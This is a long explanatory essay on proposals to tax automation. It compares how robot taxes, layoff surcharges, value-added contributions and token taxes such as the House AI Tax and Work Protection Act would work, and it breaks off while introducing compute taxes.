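A tax of around 5% would change few decisions about whether to automate. With a 5.1% tax, a firm that could replace a $100,000 employee with a $95,000 machine would pay $99,845 for the machine and still buy it. A tax at this rate prevents only automation that would save less than about 5%. If AI could do the job for $20,000, the firm would automate even if the tax doubled the price.

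US taxes on income from equipment already act as a partial robot tax. Rebelo and his co-authors calculate that they were equivalent to a 3.8% tax on the price of a robot before the 2017 tax law and 1.8% after it. The best rate they find for the decade from 2018 is 3.3 percentage points above the current one, and slower write-offs like those before 2017 would close most of that gap. For the decade from 2028, the gap is less than half a point. Thuemmel finds almost no benefit in treating robots differently from other equipment, so the government could slow write-offs for all equipment without defining a robot.

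These rates are also for robots that replaced routine workers, so they don't carry over directly to AI. Costinot and Werning's method could produce a rate for AI, but only with good estimates of how AI changes pay at each income level. If AI mainly lowers the pay of lawyers and programmers, the result could be a subsidy instead of a tax.

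## How would a robot tax work?

Economists calculating a robot tax rate can define a robot to suit their model, but a legislature has to write a definition into law, and tax advisers will search it for loopholes. Few proposals have got that far, according to *A Taxing Dilemma*, an article on how such a tax could be drafted and administered.

### What counts as a robot

ISO 8373, an international standard, defines an industrial robot as a manipulator that users can reprogramme for different jobs and that moves along at least three axes. A welding arm in a car plant fits this definition, but a driverless forklift, a supermarket self-checkout, accounting software and a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) do not, though they also do work people used to do.

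When the US Census Bureau began asking manufacturers about robots, it instead listed tasks such as welding and packing, and told firms to leave out driverless forklifts and computer-controlled cutting machines. Brookings explains that this made sense for a survey of factories, where robotic arms are far more common than driverless forklifts. If a tax law used the same definition, a manufacturer would pay tax on its robotic arms, while a warehouse could replace its forklift drivers tax-free.

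In a 2017 resolution, the European Parliament suggested a broader test, under which a robot would need some physical form, autonomy gained through sensors or data exchange, and the ability to adapt to its surroundings. This test covers a driverless forklift but not a language model, which has no body. It might also exclude an old welding arm that repeats one movement without sensing its surroundings.

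The New York State Assembly's *Robot tax act* (2025), a bill by Assembly member Patrick Burke, would tax the replacement of workers by "technology", which is broadly defined as including but not limited to machinery, AI algorithms and computer applications.

| Machine | ISO industrial robot | US Census survey | European Parliament | New York bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welding arm | Yes | Yes | If it adapts | Yes |
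| Driverless forklift | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Self-checkout | No | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Accounting software | No | No | No | Yes |
| Language model | No | No | No | Yes |

A narrow definition excludes most of the office automation that now worries people. The New York definition covers all of it, but would also cover spreadsheets, so the tax office would have to prove that a spreadsheet had replaced a worker.

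### Five ways to send the bill

*Rethinking taxation for the age of AI* uses the example of a company that pays $1 million for a robot to replace ten people, each earning $100,000 a year. The table applies five tax designs to that company, assuming a 5% tax on the robot's price, US federal tax rates and, for the layoff charge, New York State income tax on single workers.

| Design | What the government taxes | When the company pays | Easy way to avoid it | Bill |
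|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge per robot | The machine's price | On purchase | Buy a machine outside the definition | $50,000 once |
| No tax deduction | The price, as if it were profit | With its profit tax return | Rent the robot and deduct the rent | $210,000 once |
| Tax on the replaced wage | The pay the work would have earned | Every year | Claim that the robot does less work | $153,000 a year in payroll tax |
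| Layoff charge | Jobs lost to machines | After the layoffs | Wait for people to leave | About $50,000 once |
| Contributions on value added | Wages, profit and interest | Every year | Move profit abroad | Depends on the whole firm |

The robot saves $1 million a year in wages, so this company would automate under any of the first four designs. The two smallest tax bills would cost it less than three weeks of those savings.

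### Taxing the machine

A charge per robot is the simplest design, because invoices record each purchase, but it also applies to robots that don't replace anyone. Brookings cites research on Japanese nursing homes where robots lifted patients out of bed and fewer staff quit, and many Japanese prefectures subsidise such robots. According to Pringle, Robert Seamans of New York University wrote in 2017 that robot taxes would reduce hiring wherever robots and workers complement each other.

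Supporters also have to decide whether the robot's maker or the employer using it should pay. In *Navigating the future of work* (2024), the public policy scholar Michael Ahn worries that taxing makers would slow innovation, and suggests that taxing employers might make them automate more carefully. The difference is probably smaller than he suggests, because makers would pass much of the tax on to employers through higher prices.

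A government could tax robots by refusing the tax deduction for buying them, using the return that companies already file. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed both ending full deductions for equipment and adding excise taxes on automating technology, according to the Tax Foundation's *AI Tax Policy*. If the company could never deduct its $1 million robot, it would lose a tax saving of $210,000, and the robot would cost 27% more after tax. That is a much larger increase than a tax at the rates of around 5% that economists have calculated would cause. Refusing about a fifth of the deduction would match a 5% tax.

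This design has no effect on a company with no taxable profit. It also needs a rule for rented machines and AI subscriptions, since firms deduct those payments as ordinary running costs.

### Taxing the missing worker

Other designs try to collect the tax that the replaced worker would have paid. In 2017 Gates gave the example of a factory worker who does $50,000 of work and pays income and social security tax on it. If a robot does the same work, he said, "you'd think that we'd tax the robot" (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *QOTD by Bill Gates on the need to tax robots*). He left open whether the money should come from the owner's extra profits or from a tax on the robot itself. By September 2026 he was arguing that robots that replace workers should pay payroll tax, according to TechSpot's *Bill Gates says robots should pay FICA taxes* (2026).

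Xavier Oberson, a tax law professor in Geneva, developed a legal proposal for a robot tax. The government would estimate the wage a person would earn for the robot's work and tax the owner as if the owner had paid that wage. Later, if robots could hold money of their own, the government could tax them directly.

The estimate is fairly easy in the first year, when the company knows whom it replaced, but it becomes harder each year after that. Telephone exchanges have been automatic for decades, and nobody knows what an operator would earn today. The economist Yanis Varoufakis raised this objection to taxing robots on a human wage. Start-ups are another problem, because a firm that used machines from its first day has no former employees to compare them with and could pay less tax than an older competitor with the same robots.

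Ahn thinks giving robots legal personality, as companies have, would provide a clearer basis for taxing them. But he accepts that governments can tax equipment without it, and the owner would still have to pay the tax for a robot with no money. His argument also relies on the claim that, in economics, only human labour creates value, a view mainstream economists abandoned in the nineteenth century.

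In 2016 Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, drafted a report suggesting that companies might have to declare how much robots contributed to their results, so that governments could use the figure for tax and social contributions. In February 2017 the Parliament voted 396 to 123 for a resolution based on the report. The resolution did not include a robot tax, but it kept a request to study legal status for the most advanced robots.

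Delvaux's reporting rule would be harder to apply to AI than to robotic arms in factories. At a February 2026 discussion hosted by the accounting firm KPMG, participants doubted that anyone could attribute value to a single "robot" when the work depends on several layers of software, data and human supervision.

### Who lost a job to a machine?

A layoff charge can be calculated without estimating a robot's wage, because the employer knows what it paid the person who left. Under Burke's bill, a company would pay an extra amount equal to the state and local taxes on that employee's final year of wages. This excludes federal payroll tax, which is much larger. When he ran for president in 2019, Bill de Blasio, then mayor of New York City, wanted large companies to pay five years' worth of tax on each job they automated.

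The hard part is showing that a machine caused a job loss. Suppose a parcel company has 200 employees and its business grows by 30% in a year. It installs machines that do the work of 40 sorters. It retrains 25 of the sorters as drivers, and the other 15 leave for jobs elsewhere. It also hires 25 more drivers. The company now has 210 employees but would have needed 260 without the machines.

The company could argue that it replaced nobody, because it grew and dismissed nobody. A tax inspector could count the 15 people who left, the 40 sorting jobs that disappeared or the 50 jobs that the company never created. A charge of $5,000 per job could range from nothing to $250,000. The New York bill covers an employee who "was displaced" because technology replaced the position, so it might not apply to any of these cases.

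Automation may also harm workers at other companies, as it did in the Canadian, French and Spanish studies of firms with robots. If a competitor lost customers to the parcel company and closed a depot, it could truthfully say that it had not automated anything, and the government would collect nothing from either firm.

A tax on layoffs that companies attribute to automation would give them a reason not to report the cause. Since March 2025, New York's labour department has asked employers who give notice of a mass layoff to tick a box if automation contributed. In a little over a year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none attributed the layoffs to AI or automation, according to the National Law Review. That could mean that AI had caused few mass layoffs, but companies also had nothing to gain by ticking the box.

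Even an honest employer sometimes can't tell whether AI caused a layoff. David Kertai of ITIF, commenting on a federal bill that would require similar disclosures, said that most AI tools make workers more productive without directly replacing them, and that chatbots taking over customer support are a rare clear case of replacement (National Law Review). If ten lawyers with AI can do the work of twelve, and the firm later loses a client and lays off lawyers, both the software and the loss of the client contributed to the layoffs.

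Better records might help a little. New York's legislature passed a bill that would require companies to report several times a year on how AI affects jobs, and in June 2026 it was awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's signature, according to the CHRO Association's *New York Senate Passes Bill Mandating Annual AI Workforce Impact Report*. But the reports would still give the employer's account of why people left.

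### A threshold for layoffs

Another New York proposal would ignore small cuts. Under the New York State Senate's *New York workforce stabilization act* (2025), a company would pay an extra 2% of its business income if it used algorithms, AI or robots to replace enough people or substantially reduce their hours. The money would go to retraining or the unemployment insurance fund. The thresholds depend on the size of the employer:

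| Employees | Displaced workers that trigger the surcharge |
|---|---|
| 100 to 250 | 25 |
| 251 to 500 | 50 |
| 501 to 1,000 | 100 |
| 1,001 or more | 250 |

Suppose a firm with 250 employees has business income of $10 million. It owes nothing if it replaces 24 people, but $200,000 if it replaces one more. A company with 50,000 employees reaches the threshold after replacing 250 people, or 0.5% of its staff. A company that makes a loss owes nothing however many people it replaces. The bill sets no period for the count, so the smaller firm might argue that it stays below the threshold if it replaces 24 people this year and 24 the next.

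The sponsors had already changed the threshold once, since the New York State Legislature's earlier text of the *New York workforce stabilization act* set it at more than fifteen displaced employees. The later version also lets officials waive the surcharge for firms short of workers, some farm production and small businesses that need the technology to survive. A separate 2% surcharge applies to any corporation that uses AI to search or analyse a database, even if nobody loses a job, so many companies would owe it before they owed the surcharge for displacing workers.

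A government could charge employers for every layoff, so that it wouldn't have to determine whether automation was the cause. American unemployment insurance already does this in part, because employers whose former staff claim more benefits generally pay higher contributions. But the charge would also apply to firms that lay off staff for other reasons, such as a restaurant losing customers, and it would make firms more cautious about hiring.

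These bills have made little progress. Burke and a colleague introduced a version in 2023 (New York State Assembly, *An act to amend the tax law*). The Assembly sent the current version to its Ways and Means Committee again in January 2026, and it was still there that spring, according to BillTrack50's *NY A03719*. MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks* reports that other states' proposals have also struggled. No country appears to have enacted a general robot tax, and the South Korean change that people call the first robot tax only reduced a tax credit.

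### Drawing a line anyway

Supporters can answer that tax law is full of arbitrary lines and still works. In 1991 a British tribunal ruled that Jaffa Cakes were cakes, which carry no VAT, rather than chocolate-covered biscuits, which carry the full rate. Tax offices also routinely separate employees from contractors, though often with difficulty. The legal scholar Francisco Ossandón rejects a general robot tax but thinks a limited one could work if it defined robots narrowly and applied a low rate to large companies in certain industries.

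The low rate limits what a company can gain by relabelling a machine. Avoiding a 5% tax on the $1 million robot saves $50,000 once. Avoiding payroll tax on the replaced wages saves $153,000 a year, which over ten years exceeds the robot's price and could justify spending heavily on legal advice. A rough definition of a robot can therefore work for a tax too small to change many decisions, but not for one large enough to protect jobs.

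Driverless taxis are an exception, because the law already distinguishes them from other cars. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to authorise self-driving cars for safety reasons, and taxi apps record every ride. England has about 417,000 taxi and private-hire drivers, 121,000 of them in London, according to Andersen (2026), in *Bör AI beskattas när den ersätter människor?*. In September 2026 the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, called for a tax on self-driving vehicles. Anya Martin, who wrote its paper, wants Britain to introduce the tax before it is too late, according to O'Malley (2026), in *Progress has winners and losers*. A tax is easier to pass while few companies and passengers would have to pay it.

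Suppose a self-employed driver makes £25,000 a year after costs from 4,000 rides, and owes about £3,200 in income tax and National Insurance. A charge of about 80p a ride on the robotaxis that replaced the driver would raise the same amount. It would raise more if cheaper rides attracted more passengers. An operator would find it hard to hide the rides, but it might put an attendant in the driver's seat if the tax applied only to rides where that seat was empty.

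Since 2020, San Francisco has taxed private robotaxi rides at 3.25% of the fare, or 65 cents on $20, the same rate as for rides with a human driver. The tax raises money from automation without discouraging it, which is why Korinek and Lockwood prefer such taxes in Brookings' *Future tax policy*.

Andersen asks why only cars should be taxed when AI is replacing people in many other industries. A call centre that replaced 500 people with software would owe nothing under a robotaxi tax. The best reason to start with cars is that the tax office can identify them, but that does not help the call-centre staff who lost their jobs.

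### Taxing value added instead of payroll

A government can avoid defining robots by changing what it bases employers' social contributions on. Most countries charge a percentage of wages. They could instead charge a percentage of value added, which is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms, and includes profit and interest as well as wages.

Suppose a cleaning company and a bottling plant each have value added of €10 million. Wages make up €8 million of it at the cleaning company and €2 million at the plant. A 20% contribution on wages costs the cleaning company €1.6 million and the plant €400,000. A 10% contribution on value added raises the same total, but each pays €1 million. Under the value-added contribution, the cleaning company's bill would not fall if it replaced some staff with machines and its value added stayed the same.

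Whether that happens depends on how the law treats depreciation, the yearly loss in a machine's value. Suppose a machine that loses €95,000 of value a year replaces a worker who costs €100,000. If the firm can subtract depreciation, its value added falls by €95,000 and it saves €9,500 in contributions, so the system still favours the machine. If it cannot, it owes the same contributions with the machine as with the worker, but the government then taxes a business input, which economists who follow Diamond and Mirrlees oppose.

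An AI subscription is a purchase from another firm, so its cost doesn't count toward the customer's value added. If €20,000 of software replaces the same worker and prices don't change, €80,000 stays in the customer's tax base as extra profit. The other €20,000 moves to the AI company, which may be abroad.

Austria and Germany have debated this idea for decades. Alfred Dallinger, Austria's social minister in the 1980s, campaigned for a value-added contribution, and Chancellor Christian Kern revived the proposal in 2016. Opponents called it a machine tax and said it would punish firms that invest. West German Social Democrats proposed a similar "machine contribution", but neither country adopted such a contribution.

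Italy did introduce a similar tax in 1998, a regional business tax called IRAP, which replaced employers' health contributions among other charges. Firms could subtract materials and depreciation but not wages or interest, so even a loss-making company could owe it. The rate started at 4.25% and is now normally 3.9%. IRAP shows that a tax office can use companies' ordinary accounts to collect a tax on value added.

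Businesses complained that the tax made hiring expensive, and since 2015 they have been able to deduct the full cost of permanent employees. If all their staff were permanent, the cleaning company's bill at 3.9% would have fallen from €390,000 to €78,000, and the bottling plant's from €390,000 to €312,000. Italy's tax is now heavier on firms with more machines and fewer permanent staff, and the country did not have to define a robot. But firms can still deduct their machines' depreciation, and at 3.9% of profit and interest the tax adds little to the cost of automating.

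## How would a token tax work?

A token tax avoids the need to define a robot, because AI companies already count tokens to bill customers. But the count depends on how each company's software works, and the same job can have very different token counts and prices on two models.

### From prompt to bill

Suppose a law firm sends a model a 6,000-word contract and asks which clauses are unusual. The software splits the text into about 8,000 input tokens. Like many recent models, this one then uses another 5,000 tokens to reason in text that the customer usually cannot see in full. The answer adds 1,000 output tokens. Providers generally charge several times as much for output as for input, and bill hidden reasoning at the output price.

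The table compares a large model that costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens with a small one that costs 10 cents and 40 cents. These are round figures for illustration, but gaps of this size are common. The last two rows show Cuban's charge at its upper limit of 50 cents per million tokens and a tax of 3% of the price.

| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Input (8,000 tokens) | 2.4 cents | 0.08 cents |
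| Hidden reasoning (5,000 tokens) | 7.5 cents | 0.2 cents |
| Answer (1,000 tokens) | 1.5 cents | 0.04 cents |
| Price before tax | 11.4 cents | 0.32 cents |
| Fixed charge | 0.7 cents (6% of the price) | 0.7 cents (219% of the price) |
| 3% of the price | 0.34 cents | 0.01 cents |

The fixed charge adds 6% to the cost of the large model and more than triples the cost of the small one, so the large model goes from costing 36 times as much as the small one to 12 times as much. Some customers would switch to the large model, which needs more computing power for the same work, and others would give up on the task. The 3% tax does not change the ratio between the two prices.

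Token counts also vary with the language and with the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026) summarises a critique of Cuban's proposal by David Friedman, who points out that a text in Mandarin takes two to three times as many tokens as the same text in English. Some languages with little training data take 10 to 15 times as many. Speakers of those languages already pay more for the same answer. A token tax of either kind would raise their bills by the same proportion as everyone else's on that model, so they would also pay more tax for that answer.

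In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez suggest setting separate tax rates for different languages and families of models. That would be fairer, but the provider would have to record which language each customer used, and someone would have to decide how to tax text that mixes languages.

### The House bill

The AI Tax and Work Protection Act, or H.R. 10044, is the most detailed token tax so far. Under the bill before the U.S. Congress, the tax would fall on companies that develop large general-purpose models, known as foundation models, and on those that modify them or sell access to them. It exempts some research and non-profit uses. A company would work out two amounts each year and pay the larger:

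- 2% of the fair market value of the tokens it processes
- 3% of what it earns from AI services, plus the value of certain dealings with related companies

The revenue calculation will usually give the larger amount. Suppose a company earns $100 million from AI services and processes tokens worth $100 million for its customers. The token calculation gives $2 million and the revenue calculation gives $3 million, so the company pays $3 million. If it also runs a free chatbot that processes another $80 million of tokens, the token calculation rises to $3.6 million and the company pays that instead. The token calculation gives the larger amount only when a company processes tokens worth more than one and a half times its AI revenue. The bill is therefore mostly a 3% revenue tax, with a minimum charge for companies that give a lot of AI away.

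In a New York Times interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*, Casar gave a different reason for having two calculations. He wanted to stop companies from "rapidly changing the definition of a token". That is a real danger for a fixed charge, but less of one for a tax on value, because a company that doubled the size of its tokens would sell half as many at twice the price, for the same total value.

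The effect on free chatbots depends on which tokens count. The press release from Casar's office, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), describes the first calculation as covering the tokens that companies sell, and free tokens are not sold. Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026) mentions only input tokens, which make up about a fifth of the large model's price in the contract example.

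The starting rates apply while unemployment is 5% or lower, and both rise if unemployment goes higher. The bill uses the U-4 measure, which counts the usual unemployed plus people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none. U-4 does not distinguish between causes of unemployment, so job losses in a banking crisis would also raise the tax on AI, when customers could least afford it. It would also miss some people harmed by automation, such as accountants who retire early after a layoff. The Treasury could suspend the tax in an extraordinary national emergency.

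Open-weight models have a separate rule because their makers often give them away and earn nothing from later use. A company that deploys one would pay the tax only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. Two law firms doing the same work with AI could therefore face different taxes. If one buys tokens from a provider, the provider owes the tax whatever the tokens are for and will probably pass some of it on to the firm. If the other runs an open-weight model on its own servers, it owes nothing unless officials can show that the model cut its staff costs, which brings back the problem of proving that a machine replaced someone.

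All the revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department. The agency would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools, unions and non-profits to hire people in 17 fields, including child care, housing and local news. The jobs would have to offer at least 30 hours a week, health insurance comparable to federal employees' and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Up to a fifth of the fund could pay for training each year. The bill would also give the Bureau of Labor Statistics $20 million a year to study AI's effects on work, including lower pay and shorter hours.

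After Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced the bill in August, the House of Representatives referred it to the committees on Education and Workforce and on Ways and Means. Ro Khanna of California joined as a sponsor two weeks later. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and Casar would have to introduce it again. Democrats won control of both chambers in November 2026, so the next House would be friendlier to the bill. But it would still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. Some Republicans might support a version of it. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri told Roll Call that the push to tax AI companies was "not bad".

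### Other proposals

Amodei's idea, a 3% tax on revenue from model use, is close to what the House bill would initially charge most companies. In April 2026, Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, proposed a tax of 10% on token charges and said his own company would pay it. According to The AI Daily Brief, he chose a rate roughly in line with employers' payroll tax and wanted the government to start collecting the money for displaced workers before deciding exactly how to spend it.

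| Proposal | Tax | On a million tokens sold for $10 | On a million tokens sold for 20 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 3% of revenue from model use | 30 cents | 0.6 cents |
| House bill, starting rate | Usually 3% of AI revenue | 30 cents | 0.6 cents |
| Weinberg | 10% of token charges | $1 | 2 cents |
| Cuban | Less than 50 cents per million tokens | Up to 50 cents | Up to 50 cents |
| Steyer | "A fraction of a cent" per unit of data | No figure | No figure |
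| McMorrow | A fraction of a cent per token, on commercial use | No figure | No figure |
| Schatz | Progressive tax on AI companies' revenue | No figure | No figure |

A tax of "a fraction of a cent" per token could be very large. A tenth of a cent per token comes to $1,000 per million tokens, 100 times the price of a model that costs $10 per million. A thousandth of a cent would double that model's price. Cuban's upper limit is one twenty-thousandth of a cent per token, or 50 cents per million. Steyer, who would have put the money into a public investment fund, gave no number, according to Bloomberg Government. McMorrow called hers a "modest fee" and would spend the money on apprenticeships.

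Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii has been drafting a bill for a "progressive non-deductible excise tax" on AI companies' revenue, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills*. "Progressive" presumably means that larger companies would pay higher rates. "Non-deductible" means that a company could not subtract the tax from its taxable profits. If a profitable company could deduct a 3% revenue tax, its corporate tax would fall by 21% of that amount, making the net cost about 2.4% of revenue. For companies that make no profit, the rule would change nothing at first. The tax would fund retraining, with a living stipend and health benefits, and help state and local governments hire displaced workers.

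Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced a bill in September that would tax AI use according to the data generated, along with digital advertising and the "excess profits" of AI firms. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) reported that the bill had no co-sponsors. Kelly's office did not say how much the taxes would raise. The advertising tax would cover some AI use that a tax on AI sales misses, such as answers that a search engine gives away and funds with adverts.

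### Whose use should the tax cover?

Most of these politicians are aiming at businesses. In May Casar wanted a higher rate for large corporations than for individuals, while Steyer and McMorrow would leave consumers out altogether. Economists who support token taxes, such as Korinek and Lockwood, generally want to exempt businesses instead, for the same reason that VAT gives them credits. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, which had no input into the work.)

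Irwin, Wu and Barez also exempt business use, which weakens one of their own arguments. *Position* presents the token tax as a kind of robot tax, meant to remove the tax bias towards machines. But a firm that replaces its customer service staff with a chatbot is a business user, so it would pay no token tax on the chatbot and its reasons for replacing people would not change.

Casar responded to the economists' argument when the New York Times asked why he didn't simply raise corporate tax, which would let companies use AI freely and tax their profits afterwards. He replied that an AI tax grows as unemployment grows, whereas corporate profits "could be related or unrelated to the A.I. itself" (TaxProf Blog). This is weaker than his other argument, that an AI tax raises money before AI companies make a profit. AI revenue can grow without any job losses, for example because more people generate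 videos for fun, and it can stay low while many people lose jobs to a cheap model. The House bill links the tax to unemployment mainly by changing the rate.

The two camps would also face different problems in separating business from private use. A tax on consumers alone would need a way to identify businesses, such as the registration numbers that countries already use for VAT or the exemption certificates that American states use for sales tax. Some freelancers would still pay tax on work use, and some businesses would buy untaxed AI for their owners' children. A tax on businesses alone would encourage small firms to have staff use personal accounts. Large firms would find that harder, because they need security controls and connect models directly to their own software. Casar's May proposal of two rates would reduce the gain from misreporting use, but the tax would still have to distinguish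 business from private use.

### How much would it raise?

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing reported by Fortune in November. A 3% tax on that revenue would have raised $510 million, or about $2 billion a year at that pace, enough to pay for 34,000 jobs at $60,000 a year each. The company had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, so if it had paid the tax without raising its prices, the loss would have nearly doubled.

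A million jobs at $60,000 would cost $60 billion a year. To raise that much, a 3% tax would have to apply to $2 trillion of AI revenue, about 29 times Anthropic's annualized revenue. If the $60,000 covered everything an employer spends on a worker, the government would get back about $13,000 per worker in federal income and payroll tax, which lowers the AI revenue needed to a little under $1.6 trillion. Benefits on the scale that the House bill requires would raise it again.

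A programme of that size would therefore need a much higher rate. If all taxed AI companies together earned $300 billion a year, a 3% tax would raise $9 billion, and paying for a million jobs would require a 20% tax, even if customers bought as much as before. In his May article, Casar set the goal of creating jobs as fast as AI eliminates them, and suggested adjusting the tax rate to meet it. His model was the Universal Service Fund, a charge on phone companies that changes every quarter to cover the cost of subsidised phone service. If job losses came quickly, that approach would require the highest rates just when firms were relying most on AI.

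Replacing lost payroll tax would take even more money. The Congressional Budget Office expects payroll taxes to raise $1.8 trillion in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government. Replacing a tenth of that would take $180 billion, or 3% of $6 trillion.

These sums could become much larger if AI revenue keeps growing. Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion a year earlier. If it grew twelvefold again, the company alone would earn about $800 billion a year and owe about $24 billion. But growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, and competition could keep pushing prices down. If four fifths of Anthropic's sales were to businesses, the exemption for business would cut the $510 million to about $100 million. A tax that applied only to American customers would raise even less.

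A fixed charge could raise more, at least at first. *Token-as-a-Utility* (2026), a paper on how to meter AI services, cites Chinese officials who put average daily use at more than 140 trillion tokens in March 2026. At Cuban's upper limit, a tax on that volume would raise $70 million a day, or about $26 billion a year. But it would at least double the price of every model that sells for 50 cents per million tokens or less, so usage would fall.

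Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the House bill, said in Casar's press release that if predictions of mass job losses are wrong, "this proposed tax will raise little revenue". The rate would stay low in that case, but the tax would still apply to every AI company above the law's threshold for coverage. If AI helped workers without replacing them, sales could be very large, so even a low rate could raise substantial revenue.

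### Do tokens measure anything worth taxing?

Friedman's most basic objection is that tokens are a poor guide to value. A fixed charge per token is the same whether a million tokens produce spam or a useful legal analysis, and it also applies to the many people who use AI for things unrelated to work.

One reply is that many taxes ignore the value of what people do with a product. A petrol tax is the same per litre whether someone drives to hospital or to the beach. A tax set as a percentage of the price reflects value somewhat better, because customers will generally pay more for a model that does more valuable work.

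Token prices may resemble wages, as OnLabor suggests, but they can be tiny compared with the wages they replace. If a lawyer had spent an hour on the contract, at a cost to the firm of $100, about $14 of that would have gone to payroll tax. The large model costs 11.4 cents, and a 3% tax on that raises a third of a cent. To collect $14, the government would have to tax the request at about 125 times its price. The firm keeps the rest of the $100 as profit or passes it on to clients, so the money can still be taxed, but a tax on tokens would miss most of it. As AI gets cheaper relative to people, a token tax will replace less of the revenue lost from taxes on wages.

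The AI Daily Brief argues that companies are already limiting AI to uses with a clear payoff, such as cheaper customer support, and that a token tax would discourage them from experimenting with new ones. It adds that large firms would cope better because they can negotiate discounts, run their own models and spread the cost of failed experiments.

At the rates in the House bill, the effect would be small. A start-up that spent $10,000 testing an idea would pay $300 more if the provider passed on a 3% tax in full. A fixed charge would do more harm, since a start-up with little money is more likely to test many ideas on a cheap model. It would also stay the same when the provider offered a discount, whereas a percentage tax falls with the price. The argument relies partly on a claim that token prices were rising in spring 2026, but Friedman's critique relies on their steep fall. Both could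 be true, because the price of a given level of ability can fall while companies move to newer models that use more tokens per task.

In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez consider a related objection, that cheaper AI leads people to use much more of it and a tax would hold this back. This increase in use is known as Jevons' paradox, after the economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines increased the use of coal. The three would exempt smaller AI companies and phase the tax in only once AI profits reach transformative levels. That would protect early experiments, but the government would collect nothing from the tax during the first wave of layoffs, when retraining might be most useful. Weinberg prefers to start collecting early for that reason.

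### Checking the count

How much auditing a token tax needs depends on its design. If the tax is a percentage of customers' bills, officials mainly need to know the total in dollars, and companies already report their sales to tax authorities, investors and auditors. To cheat, a provider would have to hide revenue, as in any other industry. If the tax is a fixed charge per token, or if officials must value tokens that nobody paid for, they need to know the number of tokens.

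Irwin, Wu and Barez propose an audit in three stages, run by the cloud companies whose data centres host the models. They assume the AI company wants to report fewer tokens to the government than it used.

In the first stage, the cloud company logs token use, and the tax office compares the log with the AI company's figures. Cloud companies already record how much computing each customer uses and whether it is for training or inference. But without access to the inside of the model, they would find it hard to confirm the token count, because the same text can split into tokens in several valid ways, and the AI company can hide its reasoning tokens or substitute a cheaper model for the one it claims to run. *Token Inflation* (2026) finds that outside checks on reported token counts can be badly wrong, and that firm proof requires trusted hardware.

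If the first stage fails, the tax office would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. Irwin and his co-authors borrow this idea from Norway, which taxes oil at an official "norm price" so that companies cannot cut their tax bills by selling oil cheaply to their own subsidiaries. The comparison is imperfect because Norwegian officials can count the barrels and are unsure only of the price, whereas AI companies publish most of their prices and the uncertainty is about the quantity. Token use also varies so much that a standard of 14,000 tokens per request, as in the contract example, would be 28 times too high for a quick question that used 500 tokens and 100 times too low for an AI agent that used 1.4 million tokens on a long task.

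The third stage would require the AI company to show outside auditors how the model generated its answers. This could settle the token count, but companies would resist it because it would expose trade secrets. Irwin and his co-authors intend it as a last resort, but acknowledge that governments would have to rely on it today because nobody has solved the problems with the other two stages.

The audit also assumes that the cloud company has no stake in the result. Google, for example, owns both data centres and the models that run in them. *Position* would apply the same duties to a company that owns both, which would be auditing itself.

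If a company changed its tokenizer, there would be new work at every stage, because officials would need new standard amounts for each language and model. They could ignore the change if the tax were a percentage of the price.

Bundled products are harder to tax. Suppose a company sells office software with an AI assistant for $30 a month. If it attributes $10 of the price to the assistant, a 3% tax on AI revenue is 30 cents. If it says the assistant is free, the AI revenue is zero. The House bill's token calculation would then apply, but a customer who used 500,000 tokens worth $2 per million would add only 2 cents of tax. Officials cannot tell from token logs how much of the $30 customers pay for AI. They already divide up prices like this, for example when a phone contract includes the handset, but they can look up the price of the handset alone. They would have trouble finding a comparable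 price for an assistant that nobody sells separately.

### Companies that run their own models

A company can avoid buying tokens by running an open-weight model on its own computers. No one bills the company for those tokens, and if the computers are in its own building, no cloud company has a log of the use. Irwin, Wu and Barez call this a core problem for their audit.

It is a smaller problem for their own tax than they suggest. They would exempt business use, so a bank processing loan applications would owe nothing whether it ran its own model or bought tokens from a provider. Only people running models for themselves and companies selling AI services to consumers would have a reason to hide their use. The problem is larger for a tax aimed at business, because the companies it is meant to tax could avoid it by running their own models. A company that spends $10 million a year on tokens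 could save $300,000 by avoiding a 3% tax, which would rarely justify buying and staffing its own servers. At 20%, it would save $2 million, and many large companies would consider switching. As the rate rose, a larger share of the tax would fall on small firms that cannot run their own models.

The House bill's open-weight rule is meant to close the gap by taxing the company that deploys the model. Officials would first have to find out that the company was running an open-weight model, then estimate what its tokens would have cost on the market. They could use the prices charged by providers that sell access to the same model. The token count would have to come from the company's own records, which it could keep poorly to reduce its tax.

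Irwin and his co-authors suggest an international register of advanced chips, with hardware that can confirm what the chips are doing. A register would help governments find a bank with thousands of GPUs, but not a design studio running a small model on its office computers. Once officials knew where the advanced chips were, they could tax them directly instead of counting tokens.

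## How would a compute tax work?

A company that runs a free model in its own building may sell no tokens, but it still has to buy chips and power them. A tax on compute could fall on the sale of chips, the ownership of servers, the electricity they use, the computing time that customers rent, or the number of calculations the chips perform.

| What the government taxes | Who holds the records | Can officials tell training, inference and other work apart? |
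|---|---|---|
| Sale of a chip | Chip maker, importer, customs office | No, because nobody has used it yet |
| Ownership of servers | Owner, who lists them for the local tax office | No, though the list may show which ones hold AI chips |
| Electricity | Power company, or the data centre if it generates its own | No |
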